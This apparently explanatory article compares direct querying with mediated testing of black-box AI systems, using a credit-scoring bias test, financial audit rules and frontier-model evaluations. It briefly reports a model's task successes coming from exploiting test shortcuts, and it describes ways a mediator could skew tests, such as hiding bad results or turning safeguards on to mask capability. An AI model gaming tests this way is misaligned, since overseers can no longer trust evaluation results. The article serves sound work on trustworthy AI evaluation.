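# Testing black-box AI systems directly or through an internal mediator

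## Black-box testing and who runs the queries

A black-box system is one whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner workings are hidden. In black-box testing, the tester sends inputs to the system, records the outputs and draws conclusions from how the two relate. Much of the software that now ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or answers questions is a black box to everyone outside the organisation that runs it.

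The term "black box" is older than AI. *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Krafft, 2024) reports several theories of its origin. One traces it to Harold Stephen Black, who invented a feedback device for telegraph signals in the 1930s. Many technicians installed "Black's box" without knowing how it worked. In the Second World War, the phrase meant captured enemy equipment in a sealed case, which engineers could examine only from outside. Researchers in cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication in animals and machines, then used the phrase for a method of working out how a machine behaves from its inputs and outputs, without considering its mechanism. Software engineers still contrast black-box testing with white-box testing, in which testers use knowledge of the program's internal structure to choose test cases.

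When a regulator, a researcher or a consumer group wants to test someone else's system, there is a question of who should send the inputs. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and controls access to it. The external tester is the person or body outside the operator that designs the test and judges the result. In direct querying, the external tester sends the inputs and receives the outputs itself. In mediated testing, an internal mediator on the operator's side runs all the tester's queries and returns the outputs.

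### Four kinds of black box

How much a test can show depends on how many of the inputs the tester knows. Krafft, Hauer and Zweig (2024), in *Black-Box Testing and Auditing of Bias in ADM Systems*, a survey of ways to find bias in algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems, distinguish four kinds of black box:

- systems of which an outsider sees only the outputs
- systems of which an outsider sees and can vary some inputs, while others stay unknown or out of reach
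- systems of which an outsider sees all the inputs and the outputs that result
- systems that are open to inspection in principle but too complex for a person to follow

Krafft's own studies show how much trouble hidden inputs cause. In a study of a regional German broadcaster's presence on Facebook, the researchers had no trustworthy information about what Facebook used to put together each user's timeline. Without that information, a strange output proves little, because a strange input that nobody saw may have caused it. In a study of Google during the 2017 German federal election, the researchers did know that search terms, past searches and location affected the results, but even at the end they could not tell whether Google also used factors it had not disclosed. An operator accused of bias in such a case can always blame inputs the tester did not know about.

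Comparing inputs with outputs gives clear answers only when the tester knows all the inputs, and the survey by Krafft, Hauer and Zweig focuses on such systems. The same methods work on a system that is open to inspection but too complex to follow, although its tester can use other methods too. Krafft points out that an operator can easily set up a test with all inputs known, while outsiders rarely get clear information about them. So even a tester who sends every query directly needs the operator, or another reliable source, to identify the system's inputs.

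### A credit-scoring system tested for sex bias

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a system trained on past loans. A regulator wants to find out whether sex alone changes the score. It knows that the system's only inputs are the fields on the application form, which are income, debts, employment, sex and a few others. The regulator writes 1,000 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair are identical except that one gives the applicant's sex as female and the other as male. This makes 2,000 queries, where a query is one input sent to the system to record its output.

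In *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms*, Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023) ask a similar question about age rather than sex, namely whether the decision would differ if the input came from a 23-year-old instead of a 65-year-old. Krafft likens the technique to "paired testing" in the social sciences, where people who are alike in most respects except the one under study approach the same organisation. The comparison is cleaner with software because two forms can be identical in everything but the attribute being tested, which is impossible with two people.

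The arithmetic is simple. Write *s*(*x*, m) for the score of application *x* with the sex given as male, and *s*(*x*, f) for the score with it given as female. The gap for pair *i* is

*d*ᵢ = *s*(*x*ᵢ, m) − *s*(*x*ᵢ, f).

The average of the 1,000 gaps shows whether men score higher overall. The regulator should also count the pairs in which the gap, in either direction, exceeds some tolerance τ. Ten pairs with a 30-point gap favouring men and ten with a 30-point gap favouring women cancel out in the average, even though the applicant's sex changed the score in all twenty. Krafft advises testers to write down such thresholds in advance, because a tester who sets the tolerance after seeing the scores can choose whether the system passes.

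A test like this can miss bias no matter who runs it. Changing the sex field leaves occupation and working hours unchanged, and these may carry much of the same information. A system that never reads the sex field would pass with a gap of zero in every pair, but could still treat women worse through such proxies. A clean result also cannot prove the absence of bias. Krafft, Hauer and Zweig say this of every method they survey, since no tester can try all possible inputs. A test of 1,000 pairs covers a tiny part of the applications people might submit.

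### The steps of a test, and who controls them

From the first draft of the queries to the published finding, the credit test has six steps.

| Step | Direct querying | Mediated testing |
|---|---|---|
| Write the queries | External tester | External tester |
| Deliver them to the system | External tester, usually through an API | Internal mediator, from the tester's file |
| Run them | External tester starts the run on the operator's machines | Internal mediator |
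| Record the outputs | External tester | Internal mediator, who passes them on |
| Score them | External tester | External tester |
| Publish the result | External tester, within the terms of any contract | External tester, within the terms of any contract |

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. With an API, the regulator's own script submits the 2,000 applications and saves each score as it arrives. A regulator working through a mediator instead hands over a file of applications, gets back a file of scores, and must rely on the mediator's account of what happened in between.

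What testers can publish depends more on their contract than on who sends the queries. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside laboratories that query the company's unreleased models directly, using their own methods. OpenAI still reviews and approves what they publish, checking it for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The credit test is a fixed test because the regulator writes all the queries before anyone runs the first one. In an adaptive test, later queries depend on earlier outputs. The regulator might begin with a single pair and find a gap of four points. It then changes the income and debts slightly on both forms, submits them again, keeps whichever version widens the gap, and repeats this until it finds applicants for whom sex shifts the score by 40 points. Each round of testing is one batch of queries, sent and answered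 before the tester chooses the next. The fixed credit test needs only one round, but an adaptive search may need hundreds, which makes it awkward to run through a mediator.

### The question as Krafft, Hauer and Zweig put it

In their 2024 survey, Krafft, Hauer and Zweig classify test methods partly by whether the tester has to interact with the system directly. Ideally, they write, the external tester enters the inputs and inspects the outputs itself, which makes the test most credible and most flexible. But if the tester can define all the queries before the test starts, it does not matter who enters them, so an internal mediator could do it. The operator then does not have to build a secure interface for outsiders and may feel that its business secrets are safer. However, the tester can hardly check whether the mediator ran the test conscientiously and returned the correct results. Krafft,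 Hauer and Zweig rule out mediation for some methods, chiefly those that change the queries in response to earlier results.

A run is faithful if the agreed queries went to the agreed system under the agreed settings and all the outputs came back unaltered. A faithful run by a mediator produces the same 2,000 scores that the regulator would have collected through an API, so it does not matter who enters the queries. But when a mediator enters them, the regulator can hardly check that the run was faithful. If the mediator had sent the file to an older version of the scoring system, by mistake or on purpose, the scores could still look ordinary.

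Operators still have reasons to prefer a mediator. Hauer and colleagues consider letting outsiders see the system's output for any input they choose, and giving them access to the system in operation. They put both in their highest cost class, whereas they estimate that disclosing documents about the system is mostly low-cost. To provide such access, the operator has to set up and maintain a protected channel. Someone who sends enough queries might also learn to build a similar system, and others might learn what to write on a form to get the decision they want. Hauer and colleagues judge testing a system with one's own inputs to be the most valuable way to assess whether it is suitable, but they conclude that anyone who demands this should justify the demand carefully.

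### Language models and agents

The 2024 survey covers bias in decision systems, software that scores or classifies people and cases. The choice between testing a system directly and testing it through an internal mediator now also arises with large language models, and with agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task over many steps.

Evaluators usually query these systems directly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define black-box access much as one would for a credit scorer. Evaluators can query the model and examine its outputs, sometimes along with its written reasoning, but not its internals. The paper reports that outside evaluators often get no further access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) say that most third-party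 evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones) have tested saved versions of a model through an API.

Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it by further training. The company ran the experiments itself because, it said, few organisations other than the major AI laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for such work. It invited outside assessors to review its methods and results. This gave the assessors less control than mediated testing would, because an internal mediator runs the tester's queries, whereas OpenAI also designed these experiments. It did change the final procedure after hearing the assessors' recommendations.

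Embedded assessment is a newer arrangement that is easy to confuse with mediation. Independent evaluators get access like that of an employee and usually work in the developer's offices. They are still external testers because they work for an independent body and reach their own judgement, whereas a mediator works for the operator. The evaluation organisation METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. Working on site does not guarantee access to the model. METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating a security incident but could not query the model involved.

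Running a test is also a much larger job with an agent than with the credit scorer, which takes in a form and returns a number. An agent's result depends partly on its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that let the model carry out a task) and on how much computation the tester allows. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, improved performance by up to 59%. A mediator who gave the right tasks to the right model but used a tenth of the agreed budget would therefore not have run the test faithfully, and could seriously understate what the model can do.

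There are also more outputs to record when the system is an agent, because "all the outputs" has to include the record of what it did along the way. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A tester who had received only a list of passes and fails from a mediator could not have made that correction.

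There are three main positions on who should send the queries. The first is that the external tester must send them and receive the outputs itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats timely API access as the minimum that third parties need, and notes that in practice they get it at the developer's discretion. The second is that an internal mediator is good enough, at least for a fixed test, and spares the operator cost and exposure. The third accepts a mediator only if there is technical proof that it ran the test faithfully. Tools for this include commitments and attestations. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that binds a party to a file without revealing it, and an attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which program it is running.

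## The case for direct querying by an external tester

One reason to query a system directly is that its operator has a stake in the result. A lender that fails a test for sex bias may face a fine, lawsuits or an expensive rebuild of its scoring system, and an internal mediator works for that lender. With direct querying, an external tester runs the test instead. The case for direct querying does not depend on operators cheating, because an honest mediator can also spoil a test.

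### How a mediated run can go wrong

Suppose the regulator in the credit test has fixed its rules in advance. It will flag any pair whose scores differ by more than 10 points, and fail the lender if it flags more than 20 of the 1,000 pairs. Suppose also that a faithful run would produce 40 such pairs, so the lender should fail.

A mediator that sees the scores first could leave some out. If it withholds 20 of the 40 bad pairs and explains that the system rejected those forms as invalid, the regulator gets 980 pairs, flags 20 and passes the lender. The regulator can tell from the row count that pairs are missing, but it can't tell whether the explanation is true, and real systems do reject some forms.

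The mediator could also run the test several times and hand over only the best run, without falsifying any scores. This wouldn't help if the lender's system always gave the same form the same score, but many systems, including language models, vary their answers from run to run. If the lender's system did too, and had a one-in-five chance of passing any single run, it would have an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

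The queries could also go to another version of the system. The lender might keep a copy trained without the sex field, on which every gap is zero, and use the original for its customers' applications. This could also happen by accident if the lender's test server still ran last year's software.

The mediator's choice of settings can also affect the results. If the mediator turns on an option that rounds scores to the nearest 50, two scores 20 points apart will come out identical about 60% of the time. With language models, the setting may be a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues mention developers who report only results with the safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it may be once users get around them.

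Editing the outputs is the crudest method. Changing one score in each of 20 bad pairs, or 1% of the 2,000 scores, is enough to turn the fail into a pass.

Honest mistakes can do as much damage. Say the regulator's file gives sex as "female" or "male", but the system accepts only "F" or "M" and replaces anything else with a default value. Both applications in each pair then reach the model with the same entry for sex, so every gap is zero and the lender passes. A regulator with its own access could make the same mistake, but it would be more likely to catch it. 1,000 gaps of exactly zero look odd, and the regulator could send a few more applications that afternoon to find out why, while a mediator employed by the lender has little reason to question a perfect result.

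A regulator that queries the system directly knows which applications it sent, how many times it sent them and what the system returned. The regulator still relies on the operator to connect it to the right version with the usual settings, so direct querying doesn't prevent the operator from substituting a different system.

### The minimum an auditor needs

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) examine what access an auditor needs to audit an AI system meaningfully. They compare access to four things: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its learned parameters, and the trained model itself. They conclude that the auditor needs at least black-box access to the trained model, with inputs the auditor chooses.

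Their main reason is that only the trained model determines how the system behaves. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on choices such as the learning algorithm, and so can two models with the same design. A regulator that read every past loan in the lender's training data might find few women there and suspect bias, but it would have to query the finished scorer to learn how it treats two forms that differ only in sex. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. In this comparison, an auditor who also had the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could inspect every component of the car as well.

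The auditor's choice of inputs matters because records of past decisions contain only the cases that happened to come up. A lender's files are unlikely to include 1,000 pairs of applicants who are identical in everything but sex. A regulator auditing the lender can invent such pairs and run them through the system before the lender uses it on anyone.

Under New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, auditors must instead use historical data from employers' use of the tools, and may use invented test data only when there is too little history. An audit may also leave out some of the history, such as particular time periods, as long as the public summary discloses this. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes the tool complies until the evidence shows otherwise, employers have an incentive to release as little data as possible. A mediator deciding whether to chase up 20 rejected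 forms would have the same incentive.

Black-box access also requires fairly little from the operator. The auditor never sees the algorithm or the training data, which eases worries about trade secrets and privacy. The same test also works on the next version of the system, even if its internals change, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. Cen and Alur list several things black-box tests cannot show, including what the developers intended and whether they followed good practice, so some audits need more than black-box access.

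Cen and Alur argue that black-box testing is easier when a firm hires with software. Without it, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and ask them to judge a set of applications, and those people could easily misreport whom they would really hire. With software, the auditor can simply query the system repeatedly. Cen and Alur also claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, though this is open to dispute. An internal mediator brings back the risk of misreporting, because the auditor again has to get answers through someone with a stake in the result.

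That last step goes beyond Cen and Alur's argument, which compares kinds of access, not the people who might use it. A defender of mediation can agree that an audit needs the actual system's outputs on chosen inputs, and reply that a mediator can supply them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) accepts in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that input and output data may be enough to examine whether a system discriminates, but leaves open who should collect the data. The disagreement is over how far an auditor may rely on outputs collected by the audited company, a question that financial auditors have rules about.

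### The rule in financial auditing

An auditor who wants to know whether a company has €10 million in the bank can ask the company for a statement or write to the bank. Under auditing standards, the bank's reply generally counts for more. *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)*, the UK Financial Reporting Council's version of the international standard on audit evidence, states that evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly or by inference. Watching staff carry out a check, for example, is more reliable than asking them whether they do. The standard describes this as a generalisation with important exceptions. An independent source may still be unreliable if it knows too little.

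A companion standard, ISA 505, covers confirmations, in which the auditor asks a third party such as a bank to confirm a fact. The British version, the FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), requires the auditor to decide what to ask and whom, send the requests itself and have the replies sent directly back. The auditor has reason to doubt a reply that arrives indirectly. If the bank sends its answer to the company by mistake, the auditor may ask the bank to write again. If the company refuses to let the auditor contact the bank, the auditor must look into the reasons and reconsider the risk of fraud. Confirmation can also include reading the bank's records through a web portal or software interface, which is close to the access an API gives an AI tester.

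The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, lets an intermediary pass requests and replies electronically. But under the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the auditor should not use one if the company can override the intermediary's controls against interception and alteration. By that standard, a lender's own employee should not run a regulator's queries. The FRC holds that employment always threatens the objectivity of experts on a company's payroll, so an auditor cannot ordinarily regard them as more objective than the company's other employees.

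The IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international standards, is revising these rules and proposed a new ISA 500 in August 2026. According to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, whereas they now only have to consider it. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for late 2027 and a revised ISA 505 for early 2028.

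The German payments company Wirecard is the best-known recent case of an auditor not getting confirmation straight from the bank. Wirecard filed for insolvency in June 2020, after it emerged that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. It had claimed to hold up to €1 billion at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Between 2016 and 2018 its auditor, EY, relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of checking with OCBC, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020).

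In its defence, EY has argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). It has also said that even the most robust audit may miss a fraud of this kind. A Munich court expects to give its verdict in the criminal case on 14 January 2027, dpa-AFX (2026) reports. Unlike the trustee, an internal mediator in AI testing is not even a third party.

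Writing to the bank works partly because the reply comes directly and partly because the bank is independent of the company. Querying an AI system directly provides only the first of these protections. It removes a step at which someone could alter the answers, but the lender owns the scorer, runs the server and decides what sits behind the API, so the regulator still gets its answers from the party it is auditing.

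Testing a language model also requires a different kind of evidence from confirming a bank balance. The model writes a new answer each time, so the tester needs many answers and has to know the settings that produced them. A bank balance on a given date is a single figure that the bank already holds, so the bank should give the same reply to a second letter.

### What testers can do with their own access

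Tests rarely go to plan, and a tester with its own access can adjust quickly. Suppose the regulator finds that 35 of the 40 flagged pairs involve self-employed applicants. It can write another 200 pairs of self-employed applicants and see the same day whether the pattern holds. It can also resend the flagged pairs to check whether the gaps recur. If it left a field blank on 50 forms, it can correct and rerun them. A mediator could do all this too, but for each step the regulator would have to send another file, wait again and rely on the operator to agree.

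The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, plans for this kind of follow-up. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. The first consists of automated tests that take a few days. If these show signs of a worrying jump in ability, testers spend one to two weeks on partly manual work, including new attacks on the model's safeguards. The most serious findings lead to several weeks of hands-on testing by experts in the relevant field, and sometimes to studies of how much the model helps people with a task. AISI writes down its methods before it gets the model but leaves the final prompts and settings open, because its testers have to tune them on the model itself.

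Besides API access, AISI asks for a version of the model without safety training, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further. It also wants regular technical discussions with the company's staff, so even a tester with direct access depends on the company's help. To protect the integrity of its tests, AISI wants guarantees that the company will not log its queries. An ordinary mediator could hardly offer such a guarantee, since it holds the whole test.

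Charnock and colleagues describe what evaluators lose when access is poor. Evaluators who can use only the public product may hit usage limits before they have enough answers for a statistically significant result, and the product's safety filters can hide what the model can do. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun failed ones. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

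Better access can also help the developer. Charnock and colleagues expect it to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, because evaluators can repeat tests and understand the results better. They also want evaluators to keep access to a model after newer versions replace it. Others can then replicate the results, and the developer cannot pick out its best runs.

Most of these complaints are about too little access and too little time, which is a separate problem from mediation. A tester might do better with a month of working through a cooperative mediator than with a week of API access. But mediation is slower, which matters more when time is short. If each round through a mediator takes a working day, a tester can complete five rounds in a one-week window, while a tester with direct access could run five in a morning.

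### Paying for access and keeping it safe

Operators object that outside access is expensive and puts their secrets at risk. Charnock and colleagues accept both concerns. Evaluators could leak what they learn or carry it to a competitor they also test, and a company may not have staff with the time or experience to set up safeguards. They think other industries have largely solved these problems. An API lets evaluators work with a model while its weights stay on the company's servers. The company can issue accounts that expire automatically, give each evaluator only the access the job requires, and log who connected and what they did. Confidentiality agreements cover the remaining risks of disclosure. To save staff time, the company can appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation, and common standards would spare both sides from negotiating new terms each time.

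NTIA recommends much the same, including vetting researchers before they get access to sensitive components. Testers can also protect the operator's secrets. AISI regularly hires or assigns people to try to break into its own systems, restricts information to named groups of staff, and gives each company and each pre-release test a code name.

The credit test would need only modest versions of these safeguards. The lender could open an account for two weeks and cap it at 5,000 queries, leaving the regulator 3,000 for follow-up after the main test. Because the regulator invents its applicants, no one would have to share customers' personal data, which NTIA warns might be needed to test a loan system for discrimination. The lender would have to pay for a secure channel, but it could reuse the channel each time it updated the scorer, so the cost per test would fall.

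Logging is harder to settle because Charnock and colleagues want records of what evaluators do, while AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log its queries. The lender could record only which account connected and how many queries it sent. That would expose a tester who sent far more queries than agreed, but not one who stayed within the limit and used the answers to copy the scorer.

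## The case for an internal mediator

In a fixed test like the regulator's, each score depends on the application *x*, the version *v* of the scoring system, and the settings *c*.

score = *S*(*x*, *v*, *c*)

The system's score does not depend on who starts the run. If the lender's technician and the regulator's script submit the same form, they will get the same score or, if the system varies its answers, scores from the same distribution. As long as the mediator runs the test faithfully, direct querying therefore adds nothing to the result, and it usually costs more to arrange.

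An agreed file of queries also makes it harder for the tester to report results selectively. A regulator with its own account could try 3,000 pairs and report the worst 1,000 as if it had sent no others. The lender couldn't prove this if it had promised not to log queries, as AISI wants AI companies to do. With a mediator, both sides have the same queries and scores.

### Which tests a mediator can run

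Most of the methods in Krafft, Hauer and Zweig's survey can go through a mediator.

Some fairness measures compare the system's decisions with known correct answers. The regulator would need past borrowers whose repayment record it knows, and would count any score above a cut-off as an approval. A measure called separation then requires two equalities:

Pr(approved | repaid, woman) = Pr(approved | repaid, man)

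Pr(approved | defaulted, woman) = Pr(approved | defaulted, man)

If the system approves 80% of the men who repaid and 70% of the women who repaid, the gap is 10 percentage points. The regulator compares this gap with its tolerance. The measure can miss bias in the repayment records.

Other fairness measures don't need correct answers. Independence, for instance, requires the system to approve the same share of women and men in the test file, whether or not they would have repaid.

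The 1,000-pair test is a simple counterfactual test that changes only the sex field. A fuller test of counterfactual fairness also adjusts the fields that depend on sex. An expert draws a diagram of which fields influence which, and the tester estimates the strength of each influence from data. If women in the data work four hours a week less than men because of their sex, the female copy of each form lists four fewer hours than the male copy. A mediator has to run this test in at least two rounds, one to gather what the tester needs for the estimates and one to score the adjusted pairs. It may need more rounds if the first diagram turns out to be wrong.

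In differential testing, the tester sends the same applications to two systems that do the same job, such as the lender's scorer and a competitor's, or this year's version and last year's. Someone then looks into the cases where the two disagree. Two systems with the same bias will agree, so the method can't detect a fault they share.

Metamorphic testing starts from a rule about how a change to the form should affect the score. One such rule is that if two applicants' forms differ only in income and sex, the applicant with the higher income should never score lower. The regulator could pair women earning €4,000 a month with men earning €3,500 and count the pairs in which the man scores higher.

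| Method | What the regulator compares | Can a mediator run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness measures with known correct answers | Approval rates of women and men who repaid, and of those who defaulted | Yes |
| Fairness measures without correct answers | Approval rates of all women and all men in the file | Yes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Scores of the same applicant as a woman and as a man, with dependent fields adjusted | Yes, in at least two rounds |
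| Differential testing | Scores from two similar systems | Yes |
| Metamorphic testing | Scores of applicants whom a stated rule puts in order | Yes |
| Adversarial testing | Scores found by searching for the applicants whose sex matters most | No, because each query depends on earlier scores |

A tester who hands over a file can't easily follow up on surprises, so the file has to cover more cases from the start. Some techniques do this with relatively few queries. Suppose income, debts and employment each fall into three bands, which makes 27 combinations. Nine well-chosen forms can pair every band of one field with every band of each other field. Testing a female and a male copy of each form then takes 18 queries instead of 54. A credit scorer also takes little compute to run, so the regulator could add a few hundred extra pairs for self-employed applicants in case it wants to look at them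 later.

### What a mediator saves

Query access tends to be expensive when outsiders have the strongest case for it. Hauer and colleagues reason that an authority that can justify demanding access is probably dealing with a system that makes sensitive decisions. The operator then has good reason to restrict queries, and so needs a protected channel. Hauer and colleagues rate costs in rough classes rather than sums of money, and they expect the cost of query access to vary a lot from case to case.

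With a mediator, the lender doesn't have to build a channel. An employee loads the regulator's file into the software that already scores the lender's customers and sends back the results, though this takes the employee's time in every round. Hauer and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for outsiders who need to see a system's source code. The company can upload each new version to a server that only a lawyer, acting as mediator, can open, but the work grows with the number of updates. Or it can let the outsiders into its own version-control system, which takes no extra work per update but needs security for external users.

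In a hypothetical case, a secure interface costs the lender €50,000 to build and €1,000 per test to run, while a mediated round costs €5,000 in staff time. Mediation is then cheaper for up to 12 single-round tests. A lender that faces one test a year would probably choose the mediator. A lender that has to retest its scorer after every monthly update would break even on the interface in just over a year.

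Outside accounts also need guarding. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. The key was on a researcher's personal cloud server, in an app whose login check had silently failed. METR was slow to notice the theft, partly because its evaluations normally use models so heavily. The key gave access only to publicly available models, but in May hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models attacked METR. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it temporarily shut down nearly all its public-facing services and has since hired a security lead.

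A tester who works through a mediator has no key that could leak, but still has the model's outputs, which can. During the May attack, METR had a database online that accidentally contained some sensitive model outputs, and a bug could have exposed them.

The operator also contributes its computers and engineers, which hardly matters for testing 2,000 credit applications but helps a great deal with a large language model. Engineers who know the system can also catch the tester's mistakes. A technician at the lender would know that the form accepts only "F" and "M", and could ask the regulator to correct its file before the run.

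Something close to mediated testing already happens with language models. While preparing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI ran it on 350 questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI also had SecureBio test the model directly, including by attacking it by hand. An outside body can therefore hand over a fixed set of questions and still do the less predictable testing itself.

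### Checking the operator's own tests

An operator can go further and design the tests as well as run them, leaving outsiders to check the work. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls this indirect verification. In direct assessment, by contrast, the auditor does the testing, and the paper's definition includes auditors who reach the model through a mediator. The regulator in the credit test would still be assessing the model directly if the lender ran the regulator's file, because the regulator decides what to ask.

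In indirect verification, the company submits evidence that it meets a published list of criteria. The auditor reviews the evidence, asks for more if necessary and checks that it is genuine, for example by watching the company repeat a calculation. The lender might recompute its 1,000 gaps on screen while the regulator watches. This would expose an arithmetical error or an invented average, but not that the scores came from the wrong version of the system.

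Lam and colleagues applied the method to New York City's rules on hiring software. Their criteria require the company to define the tool it tested, describe the data and justify what it counted as a positive outcome for a candidate. An auditor can ask, for example, whether the company should have compared interview rates or hiring rates. The criteria also go beyond the bias figures the city requires, because the company must have someone who is accountable for the risk of bias and has the power to influence changes to the product.

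The main argument given for indirect verification is efficiency, since some organisations use hundreds of algorithms and already have internal audit teams. Another is that auditors who run their own tests may lack the distance to judge how rigorous those tests were. This is a fair point, but it only supports separating testing from review. It doesn't follow that the tester should be the company under audit, which has far more to lose from a bad result than an auditor has from admitting a mistake. A second outside body could review the first one's tests.

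The usual criticism of such arrangements is that the auditor rubber-stamps whatever the company submits. Lam and colleagues accept that direct assessment may protect better against this, and they warn that companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. They disclose a commercial interest, since all of them work for a business that sells these audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* is more critical, arguing that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given the record of self-assessment in other industries.

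Mediated testing holds up well against this criticism because the lender doesn't choose the questions or set the pass mark, so the regulator has no ready-made verdict to approve. The lender could still tamper with the answers, but that is a different problem from a lazy or captive auditor. Indirect verification holds up less well because the company writes the test. Its value depends on how much the reviewers get to see and whether the company changes anything when they object.

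### What outside reviewers changed in the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss are a useful case because both the company and one of its reviewers published accounts of the review. The danger threshold was "High" capability in either biology and chemistry or hacking, a level that OpenAI defines itself. OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. It then trained one version on biology data and web browsing, and another on hacking challenges.

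The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and methods, and results from o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained in the same way. They also had one hour to question the people who wrote the paper. OpenAI told METR it would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days (METR, 2025). METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

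The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. Several led OpenAI to change its experiments. METR was particularly concerned about ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so that test could decide whether a model counted as High. An older version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It also added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data, built a new test from 52 procedures not available online, and replaced an out-of-date version of a virology test. In its reports, it separated the questions the model refused from those it could not answer.

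OpenAI turned down other requests and published its reasons for rejecting three of the urgent ones. One of those three requests was to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best, which OpenAI expected to add little.

After the changes, OpenAI concluded that the retrained model did not reach High. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company's paper on the experiments, reports that the retrained versions scored below o3 overall on OpenAI's internal tests, and that o3 was also below High.

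The reviewers found real faults, and OpenAI fixed many of them. But METR also asked what results would make a model count as High, and never got a full answer. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them, so METR could judge how OpenAI ran the tests but not whether the results justified the verdict. In the credit test, the equivalent would be the lender showing the regulator its scores and saying it had passed, without revealing the pass mark. When OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication, it had METR remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

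OpenAI hopes to use this kind of review in other cases where outsiders can't practically run a test or no outside test exists yet. But the argument from infrastructure is weaker than it was in 2025, because embedded assessments now bring outside evaluators into the company. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's team at Anthropic found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its agents. If a developer gave such evaluators enough computing power and time, they might be able to use its systems without leaving the whole test to its staff.

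### What defenders of mediation have to concede

Even the AI companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that reviewing a test's methodology cannot catch implementation errors or problems that appear only during the run. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes this kind of review from replication, in which outsiders rerun the developer's tests. Replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and it may require a nearly identical version of the model and the exact original prompts, which developers can't always share. But it often finds the errors that a review misses, along with surprising effects from small changes in wording.

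A mediator could carry out the replication with less risk to the developer's secrets. But if the same engineers run the same code again, they will probably repeat their mistakes. The second run would not be much of a check on the first unless the outside tester supplied its own queries and scoring code.

Defenders of mediation must also accept that it rules out adversarial testing and does nothing by itself to ensure that tests are run faithfully. The operator gets most of the savings, while the regulator and the public are left less sure of the results. If a lender saves €50,000 on an interface, a clean result may convince fewer people, especially if the lender has been accused of bias before.

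## The case for a mediator whose work can be proved

Supporters of the third position require the run to produce evidence that an outsider can check, so that the regulator doesn't have to trust the lender's technician. The operator can supply this evidence with chips that sign a record of what they run, or with a mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof. A related design offers no proof but replaces the mediator with a neutral host that holds both the model and the test.

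Both kinds of proof start with commitments. To make one, the lender runs the file containing its scorer through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and sends the string to the regulator. Nobody has a practical way to make two files that produce the same string, so the regulator can find out later whether the lender used a different file. The regulator can commit to its own 2,000 applications in the same way.

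### Running the test inside secure hardware

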